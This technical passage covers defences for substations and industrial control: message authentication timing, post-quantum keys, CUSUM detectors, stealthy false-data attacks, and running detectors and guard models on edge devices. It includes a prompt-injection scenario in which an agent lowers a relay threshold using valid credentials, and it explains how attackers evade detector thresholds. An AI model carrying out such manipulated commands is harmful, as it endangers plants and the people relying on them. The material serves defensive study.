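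The full processing time was much longer. The sender took 72 µs to get a protected message with one set of readings to the network port, counted from when the readings were available. That is fast enough for the three slower profiles that send one set per message, where messages are 174 to 250 µs apart. The sender was also fast enough for the four profiles that pack two to eight sets into each message. It was too slow for the eighth profile, at 96 kHz, where a new message is due every 10.4 µs.

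Computing the tag takes less than 1 percent of the 72 µs. With ordinary HMAC the total would be about 81 µs, and the sender could still keep up with the same seven profiles. At 96 kHz, the sender would take nearly seven times too long even if it computed no tag. That profile needs dedicated hardware or parallel processing for the whole message path. A company using a slower profile has little reason to depart from the algorithms in the IEC standard, unless its devices are much weaker than a Raspberry Pi.

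These are average times for the sender. A relay may receive several streams at once, and it has to read and verify each message. If receiving a message also took 72 µs, a single processor could keep up with two streams of 4,800 messages a second each, but not three.

### Post-quantum cryptography for the keys

A MAC works only if the devices already share a key. They usually get it from a key distribution centre, which first verifies each device with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both methods. Substation equipment stays in service for a long time, so Hussain and colleagues replace this step with ML-KEM, which is a NIST standard for agreeing on a secret and should resist quantum computers.

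Each device receives its own long-term secret over a secure offline channel. To join the network, it uses the centre's public key to create a new shared secret and an encrypted copy of it. It sends the copy with a tag that proves it also knows its long-term secret. The centre decrypts the copy, checks the tag and replies with its own tag. Both sides then have a session key, which protects the group key during delivery. On the Raspberry Pi, each ML-KEM operation took between 44 and 114 µs. Devices run this exchange only occasionally and no trip order has to wait for it, so even a much slower exchange would be acceptable.

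The centre becomes a valuable target because it derives every device's long-term secret from one master secret. Anyone who copied it could impersonate any device to the centre.

Signing every message with a post-quantum signature would take too much space and time. A signature from ML-DSA, one of the NIST standards, is 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, according to *Performance Analysis of Quantum-Secure Digital Signature Algorithms in Blockchain* (2026), while a standard Ethernet frame carries 1,500 bytes. At 4,800 messages a second, even the shortest of these signatures would add 93 Mbit/s, nearly enough to fill a 100 Mbit/s network, whereas 16-byte tags add 0.6 Mbit/s. Long signatures are also a problem for messages between automated vehicles, because they occupy the channel for longer and force the sender to split messages, according to *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum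 Message Authentication* (2026).

Signing times also rule out Falcon and SPHINCS+. *Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum-Safe Security* (2025) gives 0.65 ms for ML-DSA, 3.28 ms for Falcon and 131.9 ms for SPHINCS+. Falcon's signatures are more compact than ML-DSA's, but creating one takes longer than the 3 ms allowed for a trip message. Small devices may also lack the memory. *Fast and Post-Quantum Authentication for Real-time Next Generation Networks with Bloom Filter* (2024) reports that Falcon and ML-DSA each need more than 110 KB on one common embedded processor.

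### Are learned detectors too slow?

Machine-learning methods can be fast enough for GOOSE's delivery times, according to two sets of measurements. On speed at least, this contradicts Herath and colleagues, who write that these methods are not designed for such times, which leaves cryptography and simple rules as the only real-time defences.

*Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (Cibin, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that uses the regular timing of Sampled Values. On a 50 Hz grid, message number c should arrive c/4,000 of a second after the second begins. Real messages deviate slightly, and the filter continually fits a probability curve to the recent deviations. When two messages arrive with the same counter, it keeps the one with the more likely timing. The filter added about 150 µs of delay and handled more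 than 100,000 messages a second.

The filter stopped at least 98.5 percent of forged messages and rejected fewer than 0.8 percent of genuine ones in attacks on two testbeds, one of them with industrial equipment at the Belgian grid operator Elia. Without an attack, it rejected between 0.005 and 0.35 percent of messages. The upper figure equals about 17 messages a second, but most of the rejected messages were more than 3 ms late, so a relay would have discarded them anyway.

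The filter also works against an attacker who has stolen the group key, because a forged message with a correct tag can still arrive at the wrong time. The best-timed attack was off by 178 µs on average. An attacker who matched the timing exactly would get about half of the forged messages through, but Cibin and colleagues think such exact timing would take dedicated hardware.

The system checks each message with a fitted statistical curve, not a neural network. It uses neural networks to detect a compromised device that intercepts the whole stream and replaces it. They process 200 messages at a time, which take 42 to 50 ms to collect. This is too slow to stop a single message but can still be useful. In an example the researchers give, a relay trips only after the current has been too high for 200 ms, so an alarm could come first, but faster kinds of protection would leave no time for one.

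Moore tested neural networks directly on GOOSE messages. Four of them took between 0.04 and 1.9 ms per prediction on a desktop computer with a graphics card. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, took 21.8 ms, partly because of overhead in the software library. The neural networks were fast enough on this computer, but a substation device without a graphics card would be slower.

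Accuracy was a bigger problem. Moore scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The best neural network scored 0.87 on data like its training data and 0.20 on data from another testbed. The random forest fell from 0.95 to 0.14. Moore replaced measurements missing from the second dataset with zeros, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a utility could not train such a detector once and trust it to block messages in all its substations.

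### A correct tag on a harmful command

Suppose a prompt injection causes an agent to lower the current at which a relay trips. The agent is allowed to change this setting, so it sends the command with its own valid credentials and the relay accepts it. The relay then treats the normal load as a fault and publishes a trip order. The order has a correct tag and the expected numbers, so it passes both the MAC check and the rules, and the breaker opens.

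If the agent raises the threshold instead, the relay may not react to a real fault. It then sends no trip order, so there is no message to check.

Authentication shows that a message came from a key holder and was not altered in transit. It cannot show that a command is safe, so the system also needs separate limits on what an authorised agent may do. It also cannot show that a measurement is true. If someone has tampered with a sensor, the merging unit will still put a correct authentication tag on a false but plausible reading.

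## Detection delay, time to harm and false alarms

A detector that monitors the physical process can reveal harmful commands and false readings that pass every check on the messages, because engineers can predict how a water level, temperature or voltage should respond. But the alarm has to come early enough for someone to act on it.

### The time-to-harm condition

Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm. Time to harm is the time from the start of the attack to damage or an unsafe state if nobody intervenes. Detection can prevent the harm only if

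detection delay + decision time + actuator time < time to harm

Suppose a tank has a base of 2 m² and overflows at 1.5 m. The level is 1.0 m when an attacker opens the inlet valve, and water flows in at 0.02 m³/s. The level rises by 0.02 / 2 = 0.01 m every second, so the tank overflows after 50 s. The valve takes 10 s to close, which leaves about 40 s to detect the attack and decide what to do. The available time is slightly longer because the flow shrinks while the valve closes. If it shrinks evenly, 45 s remain.

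The time to harm also depends on the state of the tank when the attack starts. If an agent is allowed to change the level setpoint, an attacker could first use the agent to raise the level to 1.3 m, which might look like normal operation. The same inflow would then overflow the tank after 20 s, leaving only 10 s to respond.

A fixed high-level alarm is the simplest detector. Set at 1.2 m, it would sound 20 s into the original attack. If the decision takes 5 s and the valve takes 10 s, the alarm has to sound below 1.35 m to be useful. The alarm works as long as the level sensor reads correctly, but it does not sound until the level itself is abnormal. A detector can respond sooner by checking whether the level is changing as it should.

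### How a CUSUM detector works

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method adds up small deviations until together they are strong evidence that something has changed. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, describe a version for industrial processes:

1. A model predicts the next sensor reading. For a tank, the predicted level is the present level plus the net inflow divided by the area of the base.
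2. The detector subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is the residual, r.
3. It takes the size of the residual, subtracts a small allowance δ, and adds the result to a running total S. The total cannot fall below zero: S_new = max(0, S + |r| − δ).
4. If S exceeds a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm and starts again from zero.

The engineer sets δ slightly above the average size of a normal residual, so that ordinary noise does not push the total steadily upwards.

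In the example tank, the model assumes a closed valve and predicts a constant level, but each reading is 10 mm higher than predicted. With an allowance of 2 mm and a threshold of 40 mm, the total grows by 8 mm a second and passes the threshold after 6 s, ignoring noise. If a smaller inflow raised the level by 3 mm a second, the total would grow by 1 mm a second and the alarm would come after 41 s. If the level rose by 2 mm a second, the total would never grow.

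Most earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues reviewed test each residual separately. The researchers compared this approach with CUSUM, which accumulates residuals over time, on a room-sized water treatment plant. They set both to the same false-alarm probability. When a compromised acid pump kept running while reporting that it was off, only CUSUM detected the attack.

CUSUM remains in use. *Digital Twin Degradation* (2026) applies it to the differences between a plant and its digital twin, a software model updated with measurements from the real equipment. The method detected attacks early and with few false alarms on two industrial test datasets, but its performance varied between them.

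### Why subtle attacks take longer to detect

The average detection delay, counted in samples, is roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

Here γ is the average number of samples between false alarms, and D measures how far attack data differ from normal data. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that no detector can do much better than this when false alarms are rare. A form of CUSUM that uses the exact probabilities of normal and attack data reaches this bound. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) credits George Moustakides with proving in 1986 that this form is optimal for any false-alarm limit.

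For each reading, the detector calculates the ratio of the reading's probability during an attack to its probability in normal operation. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of that ratio during an attack. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to language model errors, explains the formula in terms of evidence: each sample adds D units on average, and the false-alarm limit requires ln(γ) units before the alarm.

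If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the attack shifts the readings by m, then D = m² / (2σ²). A shift as large as the standard deviation gives a D of 0.5, and a shift one-seventh as large gives about 0.01. The table shows the delays at one sample per second.

| Average time between false alarms | Delay if D = 0.5 | Delay if D = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 s | 14 minutes |
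| 1 day | 23 s | 19 minutes |
| 1 year | 35 s | 29 minutes |

Accepting a false alarm every hour instead of every year only halves the detection delay, while the subtler attack takes 50 times as long to detect. Reducing the noise helps far more than accepting more false alarms. If a better sensor or model halves σ, D quadruples and the 35 s delay falls to about 9 s.

With one false alarm a year and a D of 0.5, the tank's detector takes an average of 35 of the 40 s available. A fixed rule could close the valve in the remaining 5 s, but an operator probably could not, and neither could GPT-6 Astra at its median response time of 32 s. Because 35 s is an average, some alarms would come too late even for the fixed rule. The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes independent samples and a designer who knows what attack data look like.

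A weaker attack usually takes longer to do harm, but the detection delay can grow faster than the time to harm. Suppose the tank's readings have noise of 10 mm, so that the original attack has a D of 0.5. If the attacker halves the inflow, the tank overflows after 100 s instead of 50 s, but D falls to a quarter of its value and the average delay rises from 35 s to 138 s. On average, the CUSUM alarm then comes 38 s after the overflow, whereas in the original attack it comes 15 s before. A fixed alarm at 1.2 m would catch the weaker attack after 40 s, so it is worth keeping both alarms.

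*CyFence* (2025), which presents a design for protecting controllers, similarly warns that behaviour close to normal takes longer to detect, and that designers need to check that the detection time suits the process.

### Attacks that stay below the threshold

An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can try to stay below it. Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model, the test and all its settings, and who adapts whenever the defender changes them. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by definition, so the researchers measure how far the attacker can push the process in a given time without raising an alarm, and compare that with the average time between false alarms.

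A test that judges each reading separately lets the attacker falsify every reading by almost the full threshold. With CUSUM, the attacker can use up the threshold only once and is then limited to the allowance δ per reading. In the example tank, the attacker could report a level 2 mm lower than predicted every second. The controller would add water to replace the apparent loss, so the real level would rise by 2 mm a second and the tank would overflow after about four minutes, with no alarm. If the detector judged each reading separately and tolerated errors of 10 mm, the tank would overflow in 50 s.

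Urbina and colleagues tested this on a real tank in the water plant, where the attacker had to hide a 0.3 m rise in the water level to cause an overflow. If the defender tested each reading separately, preventing a spill meant accepting many false alarms. With CUSUM, a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes was enough to prevent a spill, though that is still eight or nine false alarms a day from a single tank. The rate is a rough estimate, because eight hours of normal operation would produce only about three false alarms.

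In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage filters and pipes. This took less than three minutes against the simpler models and more than five against the most detailed one. None of the models could prevent the damage if the attacker had enough time, so they are useful because they give other defences a few more minutes to act.

The control formula can also limit the damage. Urbina and colleagues simulated an attack on equipment that regulates grid frequency. When the controller used only the proportional term of a PID controller, the attacker could hold the frequency away from 60 Hz. Adding the integral term, which responds to persistent error, brought the frequency back. The integral term did not help against falsified sensor readings, because the controller then corrects an error that does not exist.

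Later work has narrowed the attacker's options. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) shows how to choose the CUSUM threshold for a desired false-alarm rate and analyses how undetected attacks can affect the process. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a test of whether the residuals look random. Normal residuals are positive about as often as they are negative, so the chance of 20 negative ones in a row is about one in a million. To avoid this alarm, an attacker has to keep changing the direction of the attack, which rules out the steady 2 mm drift in the tank.

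Attackers can also pause and let the running total fall before they continue. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) notes that strict limits on false alarms help attackers, because the defender must then set a high threshold. Because of noise, attackers can control the total only on average and always risk setting off an alarm by accident.

### False readings that obey the laws of physics

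Grid operators have long checked their measurements against one another. Suppose 60 MW flows into a junction, and two outgoing lines carry 40 MW and 20 MW. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 70 MW, the readings no longer balance and operators can see the error. If the attacker also changes the other two to 45 MW and 25 MW, the readings balance again and this check won't detect the change.

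Control centres do this on a large scale with state estimation, which finds the voltages across the grid that best fit all the measurements. In the simplified linear version, the measurements are z = Hx, where x is the state of the grid and H describes how the grid is connected. An attacker who adds Hc to the measurements produces the readings that a grid in the state x + c would give. The estimate shifts by c, but the residuals do not change, so their distribution is the same with or without the attack. D is therefore zero for any detector that uses only residuals, and waiting longer does not help it find the attack.

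The same problem exists with the full equations for alternating current. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) traces it to the measurements, because any false set that fits the power-flow equations can pass undetected, even if the attacker has no detailed model of the grid. According to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), the false estimate can then mislead operators and the programs that plan economic dispatch. An AI agent that uses the estimate would have the same problem and could choose actions that suit the reported grid but not the real one.

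Learned detectors can use other clues, such as patterns over time or between neighbouring parts of the grid. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) compared ten of them on eight kinds of attack. The best, a neural network with physical relationships built in, missed 10.8 percent of attacks on average. This is much better than a test that such attacks can pass every time, but an attacker who can keep trying will eventually evade detection.

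*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) argues for monitoring network traffic together with physical measurements. An intrusion that introduces false readings can leave traces on the network even if the readings are perfectly consistent. Those traces can also appear before the physical process changes, which gives the defender more time.

AI has made that extra time short. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports laboratory tests in which AI models moved physical equipment within minutes. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PLCBench*, report sustained physical effects in 75 of 240 runs that averaged about half an hour each.

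### Checking data against the mains frequency

Another way to expose false data is to compare them with a physical signal that the attacker does not control. The frequency of a power grid varies slightly as supply and demand change. In the United States it stays within about 0.02 Hz of 60 Hz, and the pattern of variation is nearly the same across an interconnected grid. *ANCHOR-Grid* (2025) uses this pattern to check whether the data sent to a digital twin come from live equipment.

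The device records the frequency once a second, typically for 10 s, and sends the values with its data and a signature. The server has its own recording of the same period and calculates the correlation between the two recordings. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. The server rejects anything below 0.8. It then checks the signature to see whether anyone has altered the message.

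In simulations with one forged message for every 500 genuine ones, the method detected 99.8 percent of the forgeries and wrongly rejected 0.2 percent of the genuine messages. With one forgery for every 50 genuine messages, the figures were 97.5 percent and 1.5 percent. The method detected 94 percent of replayed signatures that were 5 seconds old and 98.5 percent of those that were 2 minutes old. Strong noise reduced detection to 88 percent.

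Two figures in *ANCHOR-Grid* cannot both describe the same mix of messages. If there are 500 genuine messages for each forgery and the method wrongly rejects 0.2 percent of the genuine ones, it produces one false alarm per forgery, so about half of its alarms should be false. Yet the paper also reports that 99.8 percent of the alarms were correct.

Anyone with a socket on the same grid can also record the frequency and attach the current values to false data. The tests assumed that the attacker did not have the right values, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who measures them. The signature still protects the message unless the attacker has the keys. Even a perfect match only ties the message to a time and a grid, and does not confirm the temperature or power reading inside.

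Hatami and colleagues, who use ANCHOR-Grid as a case study for their method of selecting defences, write that mains-frequency checks can need 15 to 20 s of signal. That delay is usually acceptable for a digital twin that planners or agents consult over minutes. It can also be acceptable for an operator's spoken order, which can often be checked this way because recordings pick up mains hum. A control centre could compare the hum with its frequency record before a planned switching operation, and a voice clone prepared the day before would probably not match. In the tank example, the check would take up about half of the 40 s.

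A protective relay with a 4 ms cycle would go through 3,750 cycles in 15 s. The 15 s is spent waiting for the signal, so faster processors would not shorten it. In 4 ms, a 60 Hz voltage completes less than a quarter of a wave, which is too little to show a pattern of frequency changes to compare.

### False alarms per day

A false-positive rate means little without the number of decisions. A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent, that is

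86,400 × 0.002 ≈ 173 false alarms a day

A detector that checks for attacks once per second, with a false alarm rate of 0.2 percent, would raise about 173 false alarms a day. At 1.5 percent, it would raise almost 1,300. Even 173 alarms would take 29 hours a day to investigate if an operator spent ten minutes on each. Because real attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms would be false, and operators would have good reason to start ignoring them. An automatic response would avoid the workload, but it could interrupt the process 173 times a day.

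To limit false alarms to one a year, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.000003 percent, some 63,000 times lower than 0.2 percent. Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the average time between false alarms for this reason. An operator can see from this figure how often to expect a false alarm, and it does not depend on how often the detector makes a decision.

A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for confirmation. Suppose it checks a separate 10 s window each time, so that it makes 8,640 decisions a day and raises about 17 false alarms. Requiring two suspicious windows in a row reduces false alarms to about one a month, and requiring three reduces them to one in 40 years. However, three windows take 30 s, which leaves 10 s to decide in the tank example. The calculation also assumes that errors in different windows are independent. A faulty sensor or a noisy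 connection would affect several windows in a row and cause many more false alarms.

### Alarms that come too late for recovery

Closing a valve or slowing a machine takes time, so a correct alarm can come before the damage and still be too late to prevent it. In *RISK*, Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026) look for attacks that make recovery impossible before the detector raises its alarm.

One of their examples is a tank with a capacity of 100 units and an alarm at 90. The attacker makes the level rise quickly just before it reaches the alarm. Because the control system checks for alarms and responds only at set intervals, the level is already 96 when recovery begins. The operator correctly closes the inlet valve, but this takes 3 s. The level keeps rising by about 1.5 units a second and would reach 100.5, so the tank overflows. If the valve had started to close at 90, the level would have stopped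 at about 94.5.

Recovery can also cause harm. In a simulated chemical process, operators respond to an overheating reactor by cooling it and venting gas to a scrubber, which neutralises the gas. If the attacker has already overheated the reactor enough, the vented gas can overload the scrubber and escape untreated.

Abbas and colleagues generated 517 attack scenarios on a miniature factory, a chemical process and a water treatment system. In 392 of them (76 percent), the standard recovery procedure failed or caused another hazard. They also tested two published detectors. Of the attacks that one detected, 72 percent were already beyond recovery at the time of the alarm. For the other, the figure was 80 percent.

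The researchers searched specifically for cases of this kind, so these percentages do not describe attacks in general. Only 7 percent of attacks from one existing tool and 8 percent from another were detected too late for recovery. The three test systems also had no independent safety instrumented system, which might have shut down the process before any damage occurred. The problem does occur outside the laboratory, though. Engineers at a working fertiliser plant confirmed a critical case that the method found there.

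The attacks stay within the limits that the control system already allows. If an attacker controls an AI agent, a wider range of permitted setpoints lets them use up more of the safety margin before anything looks wrong.

Abbas and colleagues then strengthened all three systems with earlier alarms, limits on how fast actuators may change, and extra recovery steps. They did not tailor these measures to the attacks they had found. The share of scenarios from which the systems could not recover fell from 76 to 21 percent.

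## Limited computation at the edge

A detector has to run often to raise an alarm early. In a plant or substation, it often runs on an edge device, a computer at or near the equipment that usually has little memory, processing power or energy to spare. The same device may already be running the control program.

### The edge budget

An edge device has limited processor time, memory, memory bandwidth (how much data the processor can read from memory each second), energy and network capacity. A defence that needs too much of any one of these won't run properly, even if it needs little of the others.

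| Device | Processor | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller, as in a sensor | One or two cores at tens to hundreds of MHz | Tens of KB to a few MB | About 1 GB/s or less | Under 1 W | Serial link, or up to 100 Mbit/s |
| PLC or protective relay | Embedded processor, mostly busy with control | About 100 KB to tens of MB for programs and data | Rarely published | A few watts to tens of watts | 100 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s |
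| Industrial gateway | Arm processor, no AI accelerator | 1 to 2 GB | Under 10 GB/s | A few watts | 1 Gbit/s |
| Embedded GPU board | Up to 100 trillion operations a second | 16 GB | About 100 GB/s | 25 W | 1 Gbit/s |

The gateway's processor, memory and power figures come from *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026). The GPU board is NVIDIA's Jetson Orin NX, and its speed, memory and power setting come from *Achieving Near-Zero-Overhead Multi-Model Hierarchical Classification in Real-Time Detection Pipelines* (2026). The other figures are typical of current products, which vary widely.

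"Edge device" is a loose term. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) notes that in robotics even a high-end desktop graphics card can count as one. Most of these machines can run message authentication, since even a Raspberry Pi computes a message authentication code in microseconds. A learned detector may run on some boards but not others.

*BALLAST* (2026) describes a defence that keeps changing an industrial control system to hinder attackers and uses a model of the process to check that the changes are safe. The model had to run within 50 ms. It took 6.06 ms on a Jetson's GPU, but 165.4 ms on the Jetson's CPU and 105.2 ms on a Raspberry Pi.

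### Why average spare capacity is not enough

Suppose one processor core runs three tasks, and each has to finish before its next run is due:

- control, which takes 4 ms every 10 ms
- communication, which takes 10 ms every 50 ms
- an attack detector, which takes 30 ms every 100 ms

The three tasks need 40, 20 and 30 percent of the processor's time, which leaves 10 percent free. But if the control task cannot interrupt the detector, the detector runs for 30 ms at a time, and the control task can miss three deadlines in a row.

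The usual remedy is to give the detector the lowest priority, so that the other tasks interrupt it whenever they need the processor. Control and communication then meet all their deadlines, but the detector takes longer to finish. Its worst-case time R is the smallest solution of

R = 30 + 4 · ⌈R/10⌉ + 10 · ⌈R/50⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. The 30 is the detector's own computing time, and the other two terms add the time for every run of control and communication that can delay it. Starting with R = 30, the right-hand side gives 52. Substituting each result back in gives 74, 82, 86 and then 86 again, so the detector can take up to 86 ms to reach a verdict. An attack that begins just after the detector has read its data goes unexamined until the next run, so the alarm can come as late as 186 ms after the attack starts.

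Some accelerators cannot interrupt a calculation once it has begun. On these, a designer can divide the detector's work into pieces and run control between them. A neural network computes layer by layer, so its work can be divided between layers. Control needs 4 ms of computation and has 10 ms to finish, so it can wait at most 6 ms. If no piece takes longer than that, control can still finish on time.

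Task priority determines only which task gets the processor. The detector can still slow the control task by using up memory bandwidth or by pushing that task's data out of the processor's cache. Engineers therefore have to measure the control task's worst-case time with the detector running.

### Fitting security tasks into a real-time schedule

*Exploring Opportunistic Execution for Integrating Security into Legacy Hard Real-Time Systems* (2016) proposed running security tasks at the lowest priority, in the processor time that control tasks leave free. Running security tasks more often finds an intrusion sooner, but according to *A Design-Space Exploration for Allocating Security Tasks in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2017), running all of them as often as their designers would like can make some tasks miss their deadlines. Both papers' methods search for the best interval between runs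 of each security task that still lets every task meet its deadline.

A security task on a multicore processor can run more often if it can use whichever core is free, as in *Period Adaptation for Continuous Security Monitoring in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2019). *Contego* (2017) adds an active mode for when something looks suspicious, in which security tasks run ahead of the less critical control tasks. Those control tasks may finish later than usual but still meet their deadlines.

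These methods need leftover time, and a busy processor may have too little for the security tasks to run at all. *REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) makes time for these tasks by letting control loops miss an occasional deadline, which many can do safely. A loop might tolerate 2 missed deadlines in any 20 runs. When a detector reports possible tampering with a task, the scheduler can clear the task's cached data, restart the task or do both, as long as no task exceeds its permitted number of misses.

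Banerjee and Hasan tested this on 5,000 simulated sets of ten tasks. With the processor 80 percent busy, they found that the security work added an overhead of 0.06 percent if tasks could miss occasional deadlines and 29 percent if they could not. The simulations assume that the detector is right and that engineers know how many misses each loop can take. The method also cannot fix a badly designed schedule. The uninterruptible detector in the example can cause three misses in each run, or six in 20 control cycles, three times as many as such a loop would tolerate.

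### What a guard model costs

Guard models are far larger than the detector in that example. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts current ones at 1 to 9 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, and reports that they take seconds per check on an ordinary processor. If each parameter takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, a model with 9 billion needs

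9 billion × 0.5 bytes = 4.5 GB

This would not fit on a gateway with 2 GB. It does fit on the GPU board, but there memory bandwidth limits its speed. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and for each token the processor has to read practically all the parameters. At 100 GB/s, it can generate at most

100 / 4.5 ≈ 22 tokens a second

A 20-token verdict, enough for a decision and a brief reason, therefore takes at least 0.9 s. A processor with faster arithmetic would not help, because it would still have to wait for memory. Consistent with this, *EdgeReasoning* (2025) reports a nearly constant time per token on Jetson Orin boards, so generation time grows almost in proportion to the length of the answer.

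The guard has to process the text it is checking before it can answer. This takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so 1,000 tokens need about 18 trillion operations. If the board sustains 20 trillion operations a second, this adds another 0.9 s. At this stage, the limit is computing speed or software rather than memory bandwidth, because the processor handles many tokens each time it reads the parameters. *VLA-HWBench* (2026), which timed 18 robot-control models on edge hardware, likewise found that, on an optimised Jetson, memory bandwidth limited only the stages that process few tokens.

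Long inputs also take up memory. In *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices*, a 4-bit, 7-billion-parameter model ran on a Jetson with 8 GB, but memory began to run out beyond about 10,000 tokens, a length that a long log file could exceed.

### Measured guard latency

The measurement closest to an edge deployment was made on a phone processor. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a guard that checks each action an agent takes in a phone's apps. A 4-bit version with 2 billion parameters took a median of 4.70 s per action and used 3.67 GiB of memory. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in the cloud, took 5.11 s, including network time.

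The phone version and the cloud model, Gemini, were about equally fast, but Gemini was much more accurate. It stopped 95.5 percent of violations and interrupted 7.6 percent of harmless tasks, while the phone version stopped 71.4 percent and interrupted 14.3 percent.

Guards are much faster if they don't write an answer. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) attaches small classifiers to a language model to produce a verdict directly from the model's internal representation of the text. This takes 45 to 57 ms. The model's written reasoning is intended for later audits. The example board can read 4.5 GB of parameters once in 45 ms, but it would still need most of a second to process a 1,000-token input.

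A smaller model shortens both steps. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters that takes 26 ms and is up to 16.6 times faster than guards that generate text. Its average F1 score for harmful prompts was 87.7 out of 100, compared with 89.4 for the best of the larger models.

Guards, like agents, can occasionally respond slowly even when their typical response time is short. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a small guard had a median response time of 40.85 ms, but one request in a hundred took longer than 325.80 ms.

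A guard model can also run while the agent is generating an action. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) reports that a guard with 4 billion parameters took 2.15 s and one with 8 billion took 3.24 s, while the agents took 5.43 to 7.74 s to produce an action. The guard would finish first and add no delay if the two models had separate hardware, as when the agent runs in the cloud. On a single edge board, they would compete for memory bandwidth and both would slow down.

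### Small detectors and compression

Detectors that examine network traffic can be much smaller. Alemayehu and colleagues built one to detect floods of malicious traffic and ran it on a Siemens industrial gateway. The detector combines a small neural network, which reads the last 16 records of network connections, with a short decision tree that gives the operator a readable reason for each alert. One check took 2.9 ms and used 31 MB of memory and 3.5 mJ of energy. The network has fewer than 50,000 parameters, which take up less than 50 KB at 8 bits each, so other software must use nearly all of the 31 MB.

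The detector reads a copy of the traffic, so it can't delay control messages. On one public dataset it missed 0.08 percent of attacks, with settings chosen to limit false alarms to 1 percent. But a larger decision tree did better on that dataset, and when most of the attack types were new, the neural network contributed nothing. The reasons to use the design are its small size and readable alerts.

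The 2.9 ms covers only the calculation. Detection takes longer because the gateway must also wait for enough connection records that reflect the attack. If four records arrive each second, replacing all 16 takes 4 s, over a thousand times longer than the calculation, so a faster processor would barely shorten the detection delay.

Developers often quantize models to fit them on edge devices, storing each number in fewer bits. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Quantization lowered the share of violations that MobileGrail's guard stopped by at most 1.4 percentage points, so most of its gap to Gemini has other causes, probably the model's small size. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a 4-bit model for detecting prompt injections in text scored within 0.02 of its 16-bit version on AUROC (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

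Quantization can also fail completely. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) describes a vision model that measures cucumbers. Quantizing the whole model cut its processing time on a Raspberry Pi from 1,929 to 793 ms, but it then detected nothing. The model outputs positions from 0 to 640 and confidence scores from 0 to 1 in the same block of data. Quantization rounded all of these values to multiples of 7.71, so every confidence score became zero. Leaving the final stage at full precision fixed this but raised the processing time to 1,406 ms.

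If the same thing happened to an attack detector, it would run fast but never raise an alarm, and the operator could not tell it from a working detector on a network that is not under attack. A utility should therefore repeat its attack tests on the compressed model and on the device that will run it.

Quantizing a model does not always save energy either. *LoopQ* (2026) found that quantizing robot-control models never reduced the energy a Jetson AGX Thor and its simulator used to complete their tasks. Energy use depends much more on the type of model than on whether it is quantized. *ARID* (2026) reports that a Jetson drew 12.5 W while a language model extracted information from maintenance orders. At that power, a guard that takes 0.9 s to reach a verdict would use about 11 J, roughly 3,000 times as much as one check by the flood detector.

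ARID also shows why a guard should stay in memory. Loading one component of the model from disk added about 1.5 s to the median response time. Keeping the model loaded avoids this delay, but other programs then cannot use that memory.

### On the device, on site or in the cloud

A defence that doesn't fit on the device can run on a server at the site or in the cloud. Hatami and colleagues advise designers to start by listing the computing capacity at each of these tiers, because this capacity determines whether detection can run locally, and therefore how fast detection is and who sees the data.

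| | Device | Site server | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | No network delay, but large models are slow or do not fit | Usually a few milliseconds of network delay, with room for a powerful GPU | Often tens of milliseconds of network delay, plus queues outside the operator's control |
| Dependence on a link | None | The plant's network | The plant's network and an outside connection |
| Exposure of plant data | Data can stay on the device | Data can stay on the site | Data leave the site |

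For guard models, a site server is often the best compromise. A GPU with 1,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth could generate up to 222 tokens a second with the 9-billion-parameter model. This could cut the time for a 20-token verdict from 0.9 s to 0.09 s, a saving far larger than the delay of a local network. The cloud offers larger models, but they can be slower: in MobileGrail's tests, another cloud model, Kimi-K2.6, took a median of 25.40 s.

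The way software connects to another machine can add more delay than the distance between them. In *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026), a request to a Jetson took 3,229 ms over a remote login session (SSH) and 17.5 ms over gRPC, a protocol designed for quick requests between programs. The login session accounted for almost all of the 3,229 ms.

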